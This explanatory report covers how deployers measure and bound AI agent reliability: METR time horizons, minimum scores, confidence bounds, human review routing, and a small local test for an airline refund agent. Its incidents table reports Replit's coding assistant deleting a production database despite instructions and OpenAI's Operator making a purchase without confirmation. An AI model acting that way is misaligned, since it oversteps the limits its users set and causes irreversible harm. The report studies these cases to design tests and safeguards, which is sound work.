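The length of task an agent can handle depends heavily on the required success rate, as METR's time horizons show. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. METR measured Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, and the newsletter Every reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success but only a little over three hours at 80%.

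METR fits a curve to each agent's results. As a rough extrapolation, a curve of the same shape through those two points gives a horizon of about an hour at 90% and four minutes at 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Still, an airline that needs its agent to be right 99% of the time should pay little attention to a headline figure of 16 hours.

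The long horizons are also uncertain. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to the news site The Decoder. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that, as of October 2026, none of the newer frontier models had a published 80% figure.

### Minimum scores and hard limits

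Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a sandbox (a test environment where it can do no damage) to real use. They don't say what the minimums should be, because that depends on the job. Princeton University's submission says only that an agent handling customers' money needs higher scores than an internal research assistant.

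The costs of failure can help set the maximum acceptable failure rate. If an error costs $40, informative routing saves the airline $24,000 a month compared with using staff alone. Suppose the agent occasionally leaks another customer's data, at $5,000 per leak. Five leaks a month would wipe out the saving, so the agent must leak data in fewer than one run in 2,000.

Severe breaches need a hard limit of this kind, which a good score elsewhere can't offset. Rabanser and colleagues also treat any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint. But showing that leaks happen in fewer than one run in 2,000 would take about 6,000 independent runs without a leak. It takes less work to make the leak impossible, for example by letting the agent access only the bookings of the customer whose identity it has verified.

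Outcome consistency may also need a hard limit where customers in the same position must get the same decision. Most other scores don't need one. The airline can skip a minimum for discrimination if it sets a maximum for the errors left after routing, because discrimination affects those errors. Similarly, instead of a minimum for robustness to rewording, it can set a minimum accuracy on requests in customers' own words. It can usually treat limited variation in cost or the order of actions as a preference rather than a requirement, unless it has to stay within a tight budget or audit each step.

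The size of a test can determine whether an agent passes a minimum requirement. Suppose the airline requires at least 95% of automated decisions to be correct. In a test of 200 decisions, the agent gets 194 right, or 97%. But the 95% lower confidence bound is 94.2%, so the airline can't yet be confident that the agent meets the requirement. If the agent gets 388 out of 400 right, the score is still 97%, but the lower bound is 95.2%, so the agent passes.

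If the airline looked only at the score, an agent whose true accuracy was exactly at the minimum would pass about half the time. Requiring the lower bound to meet the minimum prevents this but rejects some good agents, particularly in small tests. Using the lower bound makes sense where errors are expensive or hard to undo, but the score alone may be enough for a tool that drafts replies for staff. The airline should choose the rule before it sees the results.

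Chatrath and colleagues used the stricter rule. An agent running on GLM-5.2 had an overall success rate of 76.2%, just above their 76% target, while sending only 10.9% of cases to people. It failed because its lower bound, 72.5%, was below the target. They also found that a cut-off chosen to just meet a target usually falls short on new cases. Across a range of targets, only 46% of the chosen cut-offs passed the held-out test. When they aimed five points higher while choosing the cut-offs, 95% passed.

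### Incidents after deployment

Rabanser and colleagues link four well-known failures to scores that they think could have given early warning:

| System | What happened | Scores they point to |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's coding assistant | Deleted a production database despite instructions not to | Severity, robustness to rewording |
| OpenAI's Operator | Made a purchase without the user's confirmation | Compliance, consistency of actions |
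| New York City's chatbot | Gave businesses illegal advice | Calibration, outcome consistency |
| Air Canada's chatbot | Promised a refund that the airline's policy did not allow | Calibration, risk-coverage |

The Air Canada case most resembles the refund example. The airline's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even after travelling. He bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral, and the airline then refused the refund. It argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" it was not responsible for. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay damages. A company estimating the cost of an error should therefore include its potential liability for what its agent tells customers.

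Rabanser and colleagues made these links after the incidents and did not test the systems involved, so the links don't show that the tests would have prevented any of the incidents. A calibration test would have exposed the Air Canada error only if it included a question about bereavement fares and the correct answer, and an accuracy test with the same question would have exposed it too. The New York chatbot could have scored perfectly on outcome consistency even if all its answers were wrong. A compliance test might well have caught Operator skipping a confirmation, but software that blocks every purchase until the user confirms it would have prevented the error without any test.

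The links are more useful for deciding what to test: whether the agent still obeys a prohibition when it is reworded, whether it ever skips a required confirmation, and whether it expresses doubt about policies it doesn't know.

### What deployers do

The most detailed evidence on current practice comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in production or a pilot. Reliability was the main development challenge. Teams dealt with it mostly by limiting what the agent could do:

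- 68% of the deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five.
- 74% relied on people to check outputs, and 52% used a language model judge.
- 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark at all, and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between live versions. The other five built their own.

These percentages are based on only 60 answers about steps and 31 about evaluation. The respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks, and models have improved much since 2025, so the figures are a rough guide to practice at the time.

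One agent described in the interviews diagnoses faults in live systems but can only read data and write reports, which engineers then act on. Others can make changes only in a sandbox, where automated checks run before any change reaches the real system. Some agents have the same access rights as the employee using them. Several teams released their agents to employees first, because mistakes there did less harm and experts were on hand to catch them.

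Some teams already route responses by confidence. A language model judge rates each response, experts handle the low-rated ones, and people check a random sample of the high-rated ones. The airline in the refund example could sample its 7,000 automated cases in the same way. A monthly sample of 300 would contain about nine errors if the error rate stayed at 2.9%, so finding twenty would be a clear warning that the rate had risen.

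These practices help explain how companies can use agents whose published reliability scores look poor. Those scores measure how an agent performs when working alone on a whole task, while most of the surveyed agents worked in short stretches with a person nearby.

### Checking a published profile locally

A published profile may not apply to the airline's own requests. Suppose an agent gets 95% of simple refunds right and 70% of disputed ones. On a benchmark with 80% simple refunds, it scores 90%. If half of the airline's requests are disputed, it will score 82.5% and make 1,750 errors a month instead of 1,000. The airline can correct for this if the report gives results for each type of request.

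Differences between kinds of work can be far larger. METR (2026) found that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. Princeton University's *Key Findings* warns that an agent reliable on open-ended research may struggle with structured customer service, and vice versa.

The scaffold and the model version matter too. Some of the teams that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed found that a newer model broke their workflow because they had built their prompts and checks around the old model's behavior. At least one team kept running old models alongside new ones. Princeton University likewise warns in its submission that a company that upgrades based on accuracy alone may introduce new reliability problems.

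A fairly small test can show whether a published accuracy of 90% holds locally. The airline takes 100 requests at random from the past month and has two employees agree on the correct decision for each. It then runs the agent twice on every request, in its own scaffold and on a copy of its database, and records the agent's confidence. At the example's prices, this costs about $1,400. The results answer several questions:

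- Accuracy: if the agent gets 84 or fewer right on the first run, its true accuracy is probably below 90%. The test has about an 87% chance of detecting a fall to 80%. With only 50 requests, an equally strict test would miss such a fall nearly half the time.
- Consistency: if the accuracy is 90%, the two runs should disagree on about 18 requests if failures are random, and on none if the same requests always fail. This indicates whether to rely on retries or exclusions.
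- Confidence: about ten requests should fail on the first run. By chance, three of them would be among the 30 with the lowest confidence. Six or more would be good evidence that confidence is informative.
- Severe breaches: even one is a reason to stop. But 100 requests without one show only that the rate is probably below 3%, so the airline still needs technical limits on what the agent can do.

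The test can't measure robustness, but real requests already include customers' typos and odd phrasing, the kind of variation the airline cares about most.

The airline should keep the full results, because they determine how much it has to repeat later. Chatrath and colleagues set out which changes require new runs:

| What changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| The required success rate, the quality of review or the costs | Recalculate from the saved results |
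| The definition of a correct decision | Regrade the saved runs, if they contain enough detail |
| The model, scaffold, tools or mix of requests | Run the agent again |

If the airline chooses a new confidence cut-off after seeing the test results, it also needs fresh requests to test the new cut-off.
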